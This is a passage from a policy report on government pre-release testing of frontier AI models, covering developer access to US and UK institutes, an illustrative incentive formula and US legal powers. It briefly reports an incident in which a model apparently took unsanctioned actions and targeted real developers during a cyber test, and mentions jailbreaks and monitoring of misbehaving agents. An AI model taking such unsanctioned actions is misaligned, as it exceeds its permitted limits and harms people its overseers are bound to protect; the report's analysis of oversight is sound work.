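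When CAISI announced in May 2026 that it had done more than 40 evaluations, it had published five detailed reports: three of the Chinese assessments and the two reports from 2024. The total may not include the Chinese models, because NIST gave it while describing its agreements with developers. If so, only two reports came out of the more than 40 evaluations. CAISI may also count several evaluations in one report, so the number of evaluations with published results is uncertain. NIST did not name the unreleased models it had tested.

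The reports on Chinese models include American closed models for comparison. CAISI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, contains an official measure of GPT-5.5's hacking skill. But these reports focus on the gap between the two countries. The text of the Kimi K3 assessment gives the success rates of the two best closed models on the simulated network without naming them.

Private weights alone can't explain CAISI's silence about American models. CAISI published the Kimi K3 results while that model's weights were still private, and UK AISI has written at length about closed American models that it tested with the developers' consent. The confidentiality terms of the American agreements may be stricter than those of the British ones, or CAISI may prioritize public reports on foreign competitors' models, which it has a mandate to assess. The text of the agreements might settle the question,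 but it hasn't been published.

Secrecy is easier to defend for some test results than for others. A detailed account of which steps of making a pathogen the model can explain would help people who want to make one. An overall score, or a description of how well the safeguards worked after the developer fixed them, would usually help them much less. Companies also have a legitimate interest in protecting unreleased products, although that interest shrinks once the product is on sale.

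Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to leaving such judgements to a few people with private access. She thinks outside evaluators are useful, but argues that the science of loss-of-control risk is too young for them to verify a company's safety claims. There are no settled methods, and companies rarely make claims precise enough to prove false. If the evidence stays private, other researchers can't find mistakes or develop better standards. Her argument is strongest for misalignment. Success is easier to measure in hacking tests, but the choice of test can still change the result, as it did for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

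METR's redaction statements are a partial remedy. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR said that, except where noted, the four participating companies had withheld nothing further that was important to its conclusions. CAISI could include a similar statement in a short public summary of each American model it tests, without revealing any test questions.

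## When developers refuse access, and why they grant it

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google have each released at least one major model that the British institute reportedly could not test beforehand. Testing was voluntary, so no developer had to give a reason, though most gave some kind of reply. In September 2026 the main obstacle was probably the American government, which had asked two of the developers to hold models back.

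### The first promises

In November 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced that governments and leading AI companies would work together to test new models before release, but nobody published the terms. The following spring, Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute any models before launch. According to a summary in the AI Safety Newsletter, only London-based Google DeepMind had done so.

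Anthropic had just released Claude 3 without leaving time for British tests. Its co-founder Jack Clark called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement", though he said Anthropic was working with the British institute. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to companies "jumping through hoops" in every jurisdiction and said Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

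AISI was more positive in May 2024, reporting "real engagement" from the leading companies. It had tested one frontier model before deployment, which is consistent with Politico's account. By November it had tested 16 models, according to *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (Hersey, 2024). That total probably includes some that were already public, because AISI had tested public models in April. Officials told Hersey that companies came forward because the institute was "world leading", and that promised legislation would make it easier to work with more of them.

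Clark's difficulty turned out to be solvable. Before the end of 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI had each let the British and American institutes jointly test a model before its release.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

The next dispute concerned Google, the one company that Politico had credited with sharing its models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that two weeks later Google would not say whether the British or American institute had evaluated the model, although Google had given earlier Gemini models to the British one. Google published a short safety document 22 days after the release and a fuller one on 28 April, which mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

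*British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter in August accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. Google then told *TIME* that it had shared the model it released in March with AISI and three private testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It had done so only after the release (Howays, 2025). *Google violated AI safety commitments British lawmakers say in an open letter* reports that Google had earlier called any suggestion that it had gone back on its commitments "inaccurate".

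The commitments Google signed at a summit in Seoul in 2024 did not clearly require a government to test every model before launch. They called for outside evaluation "as appropriate" and listed governments among the possible evaluators, so Google had a reasonable defence on that point. The lawmakers' complaint about transparency was stronger, because Google took five months to say who had tested the model and when. In December 2025 AISI announced a new research agreement with Google DeepMind.

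### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

AISI had good access to Anthropic's models in the first half of 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covered a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April. It was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network.

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the *Financial Times* reported that comparable American organisations had received the model but AISI had not. The newspaper called this the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. The earlier reports about Claude 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro seem to contradict that claim, but withholding Mythos 5.1 was a clear departure from Anthropic's recent practice.

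Anthropic did not publicly explain the decision. The British government avoided criticising the company and pointed out that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release a week earlier.

The timing invited suspicion because AISI had published its incident report on Mythos 5 less than a month before the launch. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the institute found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs involving seven models. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) notes that Anthropic has not linked the two events. A better explanation emerged two weeks later.

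On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), a senior official said "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". In its launch announcement for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said that only American organisations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to widen access, which fits this account. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico on the request, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

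The request seems to have affected more than one launch. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that AISI would not get early access to the companies' latest models. The companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. But AISI did get early access to GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that the policy was newer, or less consistent, than the official claimed.

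The White House said it wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. That is a fair reason to delay a wide release, since attackers could use the models to find and exploit security flaws before anyone fixes them. It is a weaker reason to withhold the models from an allied government's laboratory that had tested their predecessors. Giving the laboratory access would have added some risk of a leak, but the delay left Britain less time to prepare its own defences.

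The Trump administration had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a *Telegraph* report described in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said he was "very confident" that the institute could test the latest models. But he also told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to Stan's *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026). Access did resume for at least one important model, Mythos 5.2, which AISI tested before its release in November.

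After the episode, Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, expected more exclusions and called any British strategy that relied on AISI for more than two years "unserious". Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, worried about safety because he thinks AISI has more overall capacity than its American counterpart. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, wanted governments to make testing mandatory. A British law might not have solved this problem, because Anthropic would then have faced conflicting demands from two governments.

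### Governments and testers without agreements

The EU waited longer than Britain for access. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 in September 2026 after five months of talks, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The talks must therefore have begun around April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and AISI published its results. ENISA presumably had no access that spring, and there is no public sign that the EU AI Office did either.

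Anthropic promised ENISA access to Mythos 5 three months before providing it, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026). That puts the promise in June, when the US government barred foreigners from using the model, so Anthropic was probably not responsible for the whole delay. When ENISA started testing, Mythos 5.1 was nine days old, and the agency did not have it. ENISA was also testing GPT-6 Astra.

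Institutes in smaller countries have less to offer a developer because their home markets are smaller and few of them have AISI's staff or the American government's classified knowledge of weapons. Public weights partly removed this disadvantage. Japan's institute, like any other with enough computing power, could evaluate GLM-5.3 without persuading Z.ai to cooperate. When a developer stops publishing weights, these countries lose more than the United States, which has other ways to get access.

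University researchers similarly need the developer to give them access if they want to study, for example, how a closed model represents deception internally.

Developers do invite a few private evaluators, sometimes giving them deeper access than a foreign government can obtain. On 9 September, as the news about Mythos 5.1 spread, Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to an institute that had reviewed cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Anthropic was evidently willing to let some outsiders look closely, so it is less likely to have excluded AISI simply to avoid scrutiny.

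### The International Network

Governments have tried to pool their work through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The US Commerce and State Departments hosted its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, when it was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its founding members included the United States, Britain, the EU, Kenya and Singapore.

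The Network mostly shares methods. In July 2025 AISI published the results of a joint exercise on testing AI agents, which covered fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity. The Network later published a list of key practices and open questions for evaluators, and met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue that work. Shared methods can save a small institute a lot of work, such as figuring out how many times to repeat a test or how to check that a model's instructions were adequate. AISI has also published Inspect, its testing software, for anyone to use.

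But shared methods are useful only to an institute that has access to the model. They don't help a small institute get access to an unreleased closed model from its developer.

Agreements between two governments can go further. When the British and American institutes announced their partnership in April 2024, they said they would share access to models as well as research. AISI's agreement with its Australian counterpart, announced in May 2026, seems more modest, covering best practices in evaluation and the sharing of research findings. An institute could in principle pass its findings on a closed model to its partners, but the developer's confidentiality terms may forbid that, and the partners could not repeat the test anyway.

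Even a close partnership with the United States does not guarantee access. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to keep their models from British testers, although Britain had the earliest and probably the most ambitious of these agreements with the United States.

### A simple formula for the developer's choice

A short formula can help explain why developers sometimes agree to testing and sometimes don't. It is only an illustration, and its units are invented. A developer grants access if

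B + qP ≥ C + (1 − d)rL

The left side contains the reasons to agree. B is the developer's benefit from testing, such as free expert help. P is the penalty for refusing and q is the chance of incurring it, so qP is the expected penalty.

The right side contains the reasons to refuse. C is the cost of delay and staff time. L is the loss if the evaluators find something bad, and r is the chance that they will, so rL is the expected loss. The chance that outsiders would find the problem anyway is d. If they would, the developer suffers the loss whether or not it cooperates, so only the remaining share of the expected loss, 1 − d, is a reason to refuse.

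Let B = 15, C = 10 and rL = 20. The expected loss, rL, would be 20 if, for example, the evaluators had a one-in-five chance of finding a problem that would cost the developer 100.

| What outsiders can use | d | Cost of granting access | Expected penalty needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public weights | 1 | 10 + 0 = 10 | None |
| Public API | 0.5 | 10 + 10 = 20 | At least 5 |
| Nothing | 0 | 10 + 20 = 30 | At least 15 |

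A developer that publishes its weights gains 15 and loses 10 by cooperating, so it cooperates without any threat. A developer that offers only an API loses 20 by cooperating, so it refuses unless it expects a penalty of at least 5 for refusing. If outsiders have no access at all, the expected penalty has to be at least 15.

With these numbers, the developer needs no penalty as long as d is at least 0.75. Below that point, every fall of 0.1 in d raises the required penalty by 2. A government that could rely on goodwill while weights were public may therefore no longer be able to, even if the developer's attitude to safety has not changed.

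The formula may also explain why small countries struggle to get access. Suppose a developer has already agreed to American and British tests, and a third institute would mostly repeat them. The benefit might be only 3 and the cost 8. Even if the developer were certain that the tests would find nothing, it would refuse them unless it expected a penalty of at least 5 for refusing. Clegg's complaint about jumping through hoops was essentially about this cost.

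### How well the formula fits the record

The record from 2024 seems to contradict the formula. Meta published the weights of its Llama models, so it could conceal little from later testers, yet it reportedly gave the British institute no early access. Google, which kept its best models closed, did give the institute access.

Part of the explanation is that d is below 1 before a release, even for an open-weight model. Outsiders can find the problem after the launch, but an earlier finding can delay the launch or force changes to it. Meta also had little reason to fear a penalty from Britain, which could soon download the model. The formula is therefore more useful for comparing one developer before and after it closes its models than for comparing different developers.

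Closed developers have nevertheless cooperated a good deal. All five companies with CAISI agreements keep their best models closed. Because d is so low, they must either gain more from testing than the 15 in the example or fear a penalty. Both would produce the same behaviour, so it is difficult to tell which explains their cooperation.

**Expert help.** Government evaluators can test a model using knowledge the company may not have, including classified information about weapons. They can also find faults the company has missed.

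**Government business.** A developer that wants federal customers has a reason to be on good terms with CAISI. According to NIST, CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, to support the evaluation of AI during procurement. But cooperating on testing does not guarantee contracts. Anthropic agreed to American testing in 2024, yet in early 2026 the Pentagon declared it a "supply chain risk", which effectively blacklisted it. Two months later the White House was preparing guidance that would let agencies use Anthropic's new models despite this, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

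Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI may have signed voluntary agreements with CAISI to head off a stricter rule, though no public evidence confirms that motive. Axios noted that CAISI announced the agreements a day after reports that the Trump administration was considering pre-clearance of new models. The companies can't have negotiated the agreements in a day, but White House officials had briefed Google, among others, on early plans the week before.

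Developers may grant access because they fear a penalty. In June 2026 OpenAI limited the release of its next model at the administration's request, two weeks after the government's export-control order against Anthropic. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* described a strange interim period in which working with the government did not seem "all that voluntary". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). However, a source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models, so fear of the same treatment can't be the whole explanation.

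Of these reasons, the penalty has probably mattered most for American testing since June 2026, while benefits explain more of the earlier cooperation. When OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in 2024, the Biden administration had no comparable record of punishing developers.

The US government has also put more pressure on the developers whose models outsiders can test least. Its planned security review would apply only to closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). By the formula, a penalty is most needed for these developers. The review could also make open release more attractive to developers that want to avoid it.

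#### Private findings

Evaluators who report a problem privately before launch give the developer a chance to fix it, which lowers L. For example, Meta says in its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* that an outside team found a handful of working jailbreaks and that Meta patched most of them before launch. Meta could present this result as a sign of careful preparation, whereas the same jailbreaks might have embarrassed the company if they had been found after launch.

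Private reporting can matter as much as a penalty. If it cuts the expected loss in the example from 20 to 5, the cost of granting access with no outside scrutiny falls from 30 to 15. This equals the benefit, so the developer agrees without any threat.

Confidentiality lowers L in the same way, but it also leaves the public less informed. CAISI publishes very little about American models, so a bad result there may do almost no harm to a developer's reputation. AISI publishes more, so the formula implies that developers should be more reluctant to work with it. Its exclusion from Mythos 5.1 looked at first like an example, but Anthropic later gave the institute access to Mythos 5.2, so one unflattering report evidently did not end the relationship.

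#### The home government

The formula assumes that the developer decides for itself, so it leaves out requests from the developer's own government, which caused the most serious interruption so far. In September 2026 the White House asked American companies to withhold access from a foreign institute. A company in that position has to subtract the expected penalty for granting access from what it gains by agreeing. In the example, even a developer with no fear of a bad finding gains only 5 from agreeing (15 − 10), so it would refuse British testers if it expected Washington to impose a penalty greater than 5.

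The American government may have a say over commercial access too. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* cites a CNBC report that the government must now approve the partner lists for Anthropic's and OpenAI's restricted models. The White House calls participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagree. If the sources are right, Anthropic could not have added AISI to its list for Mythos 5.1 on its own. Britain would have had to persuade Washington first, which is roughly what Narayan says it did.

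#### Fast releases

Competition raises C, because a three-week delay costs more when rivals launch new models every month. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, reported in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* that Google released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November 2026. The launches were on average at most about 16 days apart. CAISI's full assessment of GLM-5.2 took 22 days from the model's release, so an equally long assessment of each Google model would still be running when the next one came out.

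If this pressure doubled C in the example from 10 to 20, the penalty needed to secure access to a completely closed model would rise from 15 to 25. The benefit of each test might also fall, since a model released two weeks after its predecessor often differs only slightly from it.

The pressure is real, but it is a poor reason to refuse all tests. Developers usually have a nearly finished model for some time before launch, and evaluators could test it then without delaying the release. Evaluators could also fully assess the first model in a family and run only a few tests on its successors, repeating the full assessment if the scores jump. Google's most criticised release, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came out in March 2025, well before the company's recent run of launches.

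## Legal powers to require access in the United States

No US law in force gives CAISI a general right to test a developer's model. The federal government can stop some releases, and California requires large developers to report on their models, but government evaluators still need the developer's agreement to run tests. People often call all of this "oversight" or "licensing", which blurs the differences between a right to test, a power to stop releases, a duty to report, and testing by agreement.

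Suppose a company has finished a closed model that is very good at hacking. Under a duty to report, the company has to tell an agency about the model and usually about its own tests, but the agency sees only documents. Under a duty to admit testers, the company has to let the agency's staff test the model themselves. A power to block release lets an agency keep the model off the market, whether or not anyone in government has tested it. Under pressure without a legal duty, the government makes requests that the company could lawfully refuse but may be afraid to.

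| Measure | Type | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 order under the Defense Production Act | Duty to report | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Duty to report | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Duty to report | Signed, takes effect in January 2027 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Duty to admit testers, with no release until the developer complies | Proposed in Congress, not passed |
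| Dario Amodei's plan | Duty to admit testers, with a power to block training | A proposal, not a law |
| Export controls | Power to block release | In force, used against Anthropic in June 2026 |
| June 2026 executive order and its framework | Pressure without a legal duty | In operation, framework secret |
| White House accord | Pressure without a legal duty | Signed, first deadline 31 December |

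### The June 2026 order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Section 3(c) prohibits using these provisions to create a mandatory licence or preclearance requirement.

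The 30 days end when the model is released to partners, which may be well before the public launch. If a company planned to give a model to selected banks on 1 March and to everyone on 1 April, the government could start testing on 30 January, about two months before the public launch. But 30 days is a maximum, so a company that offered two days would still comply with the order. The rejected May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). CAISI finished its full assessment of GLM-5.2 in 22 days, so 30 days should be enough for a similar one.

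The order is narrower than CAISI's own agreements because hacking ability alone determines whether a model is covered. A model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered. The Treasury, the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency lead the process, and CAISI's parent body, NIST, has only a consulting role.

Officials showed companies the resulting framework on 4 August. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework applies to closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them. Officials encouraged companies to submit near-final versions, which would reduce the problem of testing an early checkpoint.

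Ramkumar (2026) reported in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the framework was likely to apply to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but that Meta and SpaceX (which owns xAI) might not have to take part. The framework could therefore miss developers that have recently stopped publishing weights. For example, it would not cover Meta's Muse Spark if officials judged the model to be below the state of the art.

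Open models are exempt for now, though Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told the industry they were considering adding them. The government can still download these models after release, so the exemption mainly delays its access.

Chinese models are also outside the framework in practice. The order's text does not limit the framework to American companies, but Ramkumar's sources described it as covering closed American models. Since the framework is secret, outsiders can't check whether it explicitly excludes Chinese companies. An explicit exclusion would make little difference, because the process depends on developers wanting the administration's goodwill. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

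### Export controls and GPT-5.6

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on foreign nationals, which led Anthropic to withdraw Fable and Mythos. Anthropic restored both on 1 July, though Mythos remained limited to selected American organisations.

According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the government cited "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security, and it disagreed with Anthropic about a possible way around the model's safeguards. The phrase comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. American export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so they can disrupt a product domestically.

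This was a power to block release, and it gave evaluators no right to test. An agency that can force a company to withdraw a product can demand tests before allowing it back, but the public record does not show whether Commerce did so. The power works mainly on closed models, because export rules generally do not apply to technology that a developer has already published.

Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners vetted by the government, instead of holding the open launch it had planned, according to the risk consultancy RANE (2026). On 8 July, after 12 days of limited access, Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch. No published order required OpenAI to wait, so this case counts as government pressure rather than the use of a legal power.

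### Does this amount to licensing?

In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Adam Conner (2026) argues that the Trump administration has created a "de facto" licensing system. He made the case more fully in August in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In his view, the administration now decides what standards the strongest models must meet, who gets them early, and when the public can have them. He argues that no single step creates a licensing regime, but that the steps together do, because the action against Anthropic is an implicit threat to every other developer.

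People with different politics support the argument. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the order "de facto involuntary licensing" in June, before the framework existed. According to 高's *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (2026), Georgetown University analyst Jessica Ji describes a system of "soft compliance" in which companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House sees a national security risk.

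Under an ordinary licensing system, a company breaks the law if it sells something without an agency's permission. There is good evidence that the government gives a kind of permission. The evidence includes the green light for GPT-5.6 and 28 messages to AI companies between 25 June and 17 September, which appear on a government list of withheld records. The messages identify partners whom officials had cleared for early access to a model. They average one every three days, although several could concern the same model.

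The evidence that companies suffer for refusing a review is weaker. Commerce acted against Anthropic before the framework existed, and its stated grounds did not include refusing a review. The action showed that the government could take a model off the market, but not that it would do so to punish a company for skipping a test. Companies may still be unwilling to take that risk. Ramkumar reports that industry executives thought bypassing the review would be risky, especially if safety concerns came up later.

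No licensing law prohibits a company from releasing a covered model without a review. The government would need a statute to require a permit, and courts would quickly block a requirement that lacked plausible legal backing, according to Just Security. The courts' protection is limited, however, because a company might have to sue while its product was off the market, as Anthropic's was for almost three weeks.

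"Licensing in practice" therefore fairly describes how the government treats the best closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and probably Google's. It is too strong for the industry as a whole, because open models are exempt and some closed developers may be too. There is no public case of a company refusing the review and releasing a covered model anyway, which would be a better test of the description.

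Even if Conner is right, a proper licensing law could give evaluators more than they have now. It could specify which version they receive and how long they have to test it, and require written reasons for a refusal. Conner wants Congress to write clear rules and perhaps give the president a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review. He warns that without such limits, a president could let one party's national committee use a new model before an election and keep it from the other's.

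### What remains secret

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September. On its page about the case, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), it argues that the administration created the process without legal authority.

On 30 October the government replied that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the records include the seven-page framework, dated 31 July, and the 28 messages about trusted partners. The government says disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and would reveal confidential customer lists. It cited a draft executive order from May, which it also withheld, as the framework's legal authority.

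The public therefore does not know what the framework requires, which companies take part, which models it covers, or whether a foreign government can be a trusted partner. The last point matters to UK AISI because in September the White House asked developers to keep new models from the institute.

### The White House accord

Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An independent auditor or evaluator then assesses the same controls, and a committee of the company's board receives the reports (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

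The accord creates no regulatory requirements, but its text leaves open the possibility of turning the commitments into law later. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

On 3 December the administration's AI task force and the companies agreed on deadlines. Each company is to set up its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) adds in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that board reviews are also due in January. Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*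 that companies face no penalty for missing a deadline.

The auditors could add a good deal to government testing. A CAISI hacking test measures what a model can do but may not show whether the company would notice its own AI agents misbehaving on internal systems. An auditor with access to staff and logs could check that, as METR has done at Anthropic and OpenAI. Auditors may be especially useful at Meta and Nvidia, which signed the accord but were not among the five companies with CAISI agreements in May.

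Private auditors are a poor replacement for government testers. The company chooses the auditor and presumably pays for the work, and the findings go to the company's board. American public companies also hire their own financial auditors, but the law requires those audits and a regulator inspects the auditors, while the accord has no equivalent. A private auditor may also lack the classified knowledge needed to judge whether a model's advice on a weapon would work. The main risk is that a company might point to its auditor as a reason to give CAISI less access, though none has publicly done so.

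### Reporting duties

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on their most powerful AI models. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Companies training models with more than 10^26 calculations had to report their training plans, how they protected the weights, and their safety test results. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for quarterly reports in 2024 but never finalised it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), and no federal requirement has replaced it.

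The government might be able to use the Defense Production Act to require access to models as well as reports. Section 705 allows the president to inspect premises and property, as well as records, when necessary to administer the Act. A future administration could argue that this covers testing a model's weights, though a developer would probably challenge that reading in court. Congress also has to renew most of the Act periodically.

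California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and release a report with each new frontier model. The report must cover how far outside evaluators were involved, but a developer that used none can comply by reporting that. Developers must also send state officials summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The fine is up to $1 million per violation.

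Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report a serious incident. The version the legislature first passed would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban but kept the reporting requirement.

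The internal-risk summaries may be the most useful part of SB 53 for an evaluator, because the state can learn about a model from them before it goes on sale. But neither state can use these laws to run its own hacking test. Congress could also override the laws. A bipartisan draft from June 2026 would temporarily displace some state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

### Proposals for compulsory testing

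Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy and require developers of the largest models to take part. The department could demand the code, training data and weights. A developer that did not comply would be barred from releasing its model, and would face fines of at least $1 million a day if it released the model anyway.

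This bill would give American evaluators nearly everything they lose when a developer withholds weights, including the ability to retrain the model. The government would also hold several companies' most valuable files, so a single theft could do serious damage. Congress has not passed the bill, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless someone reintroduces it.

In November 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed a broader plan with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators working inside the companies. The government could block risky training, which would let it act earlier than if it could only block releases. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development.

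David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg*, an Axios article of December 2026. He meant that an industry was shaping regulation to suit itself, which it often does by making it too expensive for newcomers to compete. The worry is reasonable, since the plan comes from the head of a leading AI company. However, Amodei's rules are meant for frontier developers, so the costs would fall first on Anthropic and its largest rivals. Congress could reduce the danger by exempting small companies, as California did with its revenue threshold. Sacks's objection is also about who would benefit from the rules, not whether voluntary access is good enough.

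The other large developers favor different policies. OpenAI wants Congress to adopt the content of the state laws, override the states, and strengthen CAISI, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). Google prefers that an industry-backed body under federal supervision verify voluntary audits, as 高 reports. Congress also has other proposals before it, such as the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would provide for independent audits and security testing of frontier systems, according to Tech Policy Press.

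### Closed models held in China

None of these measures would easily give American evaluators access to a model like Alibaba's Qwen4-Max if its weights are on servers in China. The framework works only if Alibaba volunteers. Export controls restrict what leaves the United States, and these weights were never in the country. A court could order an American subsidiary to hand over what it has, but the subsidiary may not have the weights. SB 53 might apply to a large Chinese developer that does business in California, but it would require only reports, and the state would struggle to enforce a fine in China.

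Even the Hawley–Blumenthal bill could do little more than keep a Chinese developer's model off the American market. The developer could accept exclusion and refuse the test. If the Chinese government adopts the limits on overseas access that it discussed in 2026, a developer that wanted to cooperate might not be allowed to.

The US government has much stronger legal power over a model that an American cloud company hosts, because the weights are then on a computer in the United States. But a developer that wants to keep its weights secret may well refuse to place them with an American host. Axios reported that in 2025 the Trump administration considered letting companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. That would give hosts a strong reason to test the models themselves or ask CAISI to do it. At present they seem to do little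 testing. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* reports that Microsoft tells customers it has not evaluated the models it does not sell directly, which include Chinese open-weight models.

### Procurement and market restrictions

NIST can't make its testing standards binding, but other parts of the government can write them into contracts. Just Security gives the example of a NIST guide to protecting sensitive information, which was originally only advice but is now a requirement for defence contractors. A similar rule for AI could require companies to submit any model they use in government work to CAISI for testing. American developers that want federal business would have a strong reason to comply. Alibaba probably has few federal sales to lose, but an American contractor that wanted to use its Qwen models for government work would have to get them tested or choose another model.

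The Commerce Department can also restrict foreign technology that threatens national security. In June 2024 it used this power to ban products from Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, because of Russia's control over the firm. In January 2025 it restricted Chinese technology in internet-connected cars, whichever company made it. Just Security argues that the department could use either approach to stop American firms from hosting Chinese models or sending requests to Chinese APIs.

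Such a ban would work better on closed models than on open ones, because a customer cut off from an API has no copy to keep using. Commerce could therefore offer to let a Chinese developer keep its American customers if CAISI can test its model. The developer would have to value those customers more than keeping the model private, and Beijing would have to allow the deal. If the developer refused, the ban would protect American users, but the government would still not know how dangerous the model was when used by others.

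Adding a company to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to it, gives evaluators even less access to its models. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, was already on the list when it released GLM-5.3, and CAISI could test that model because its weights were public.

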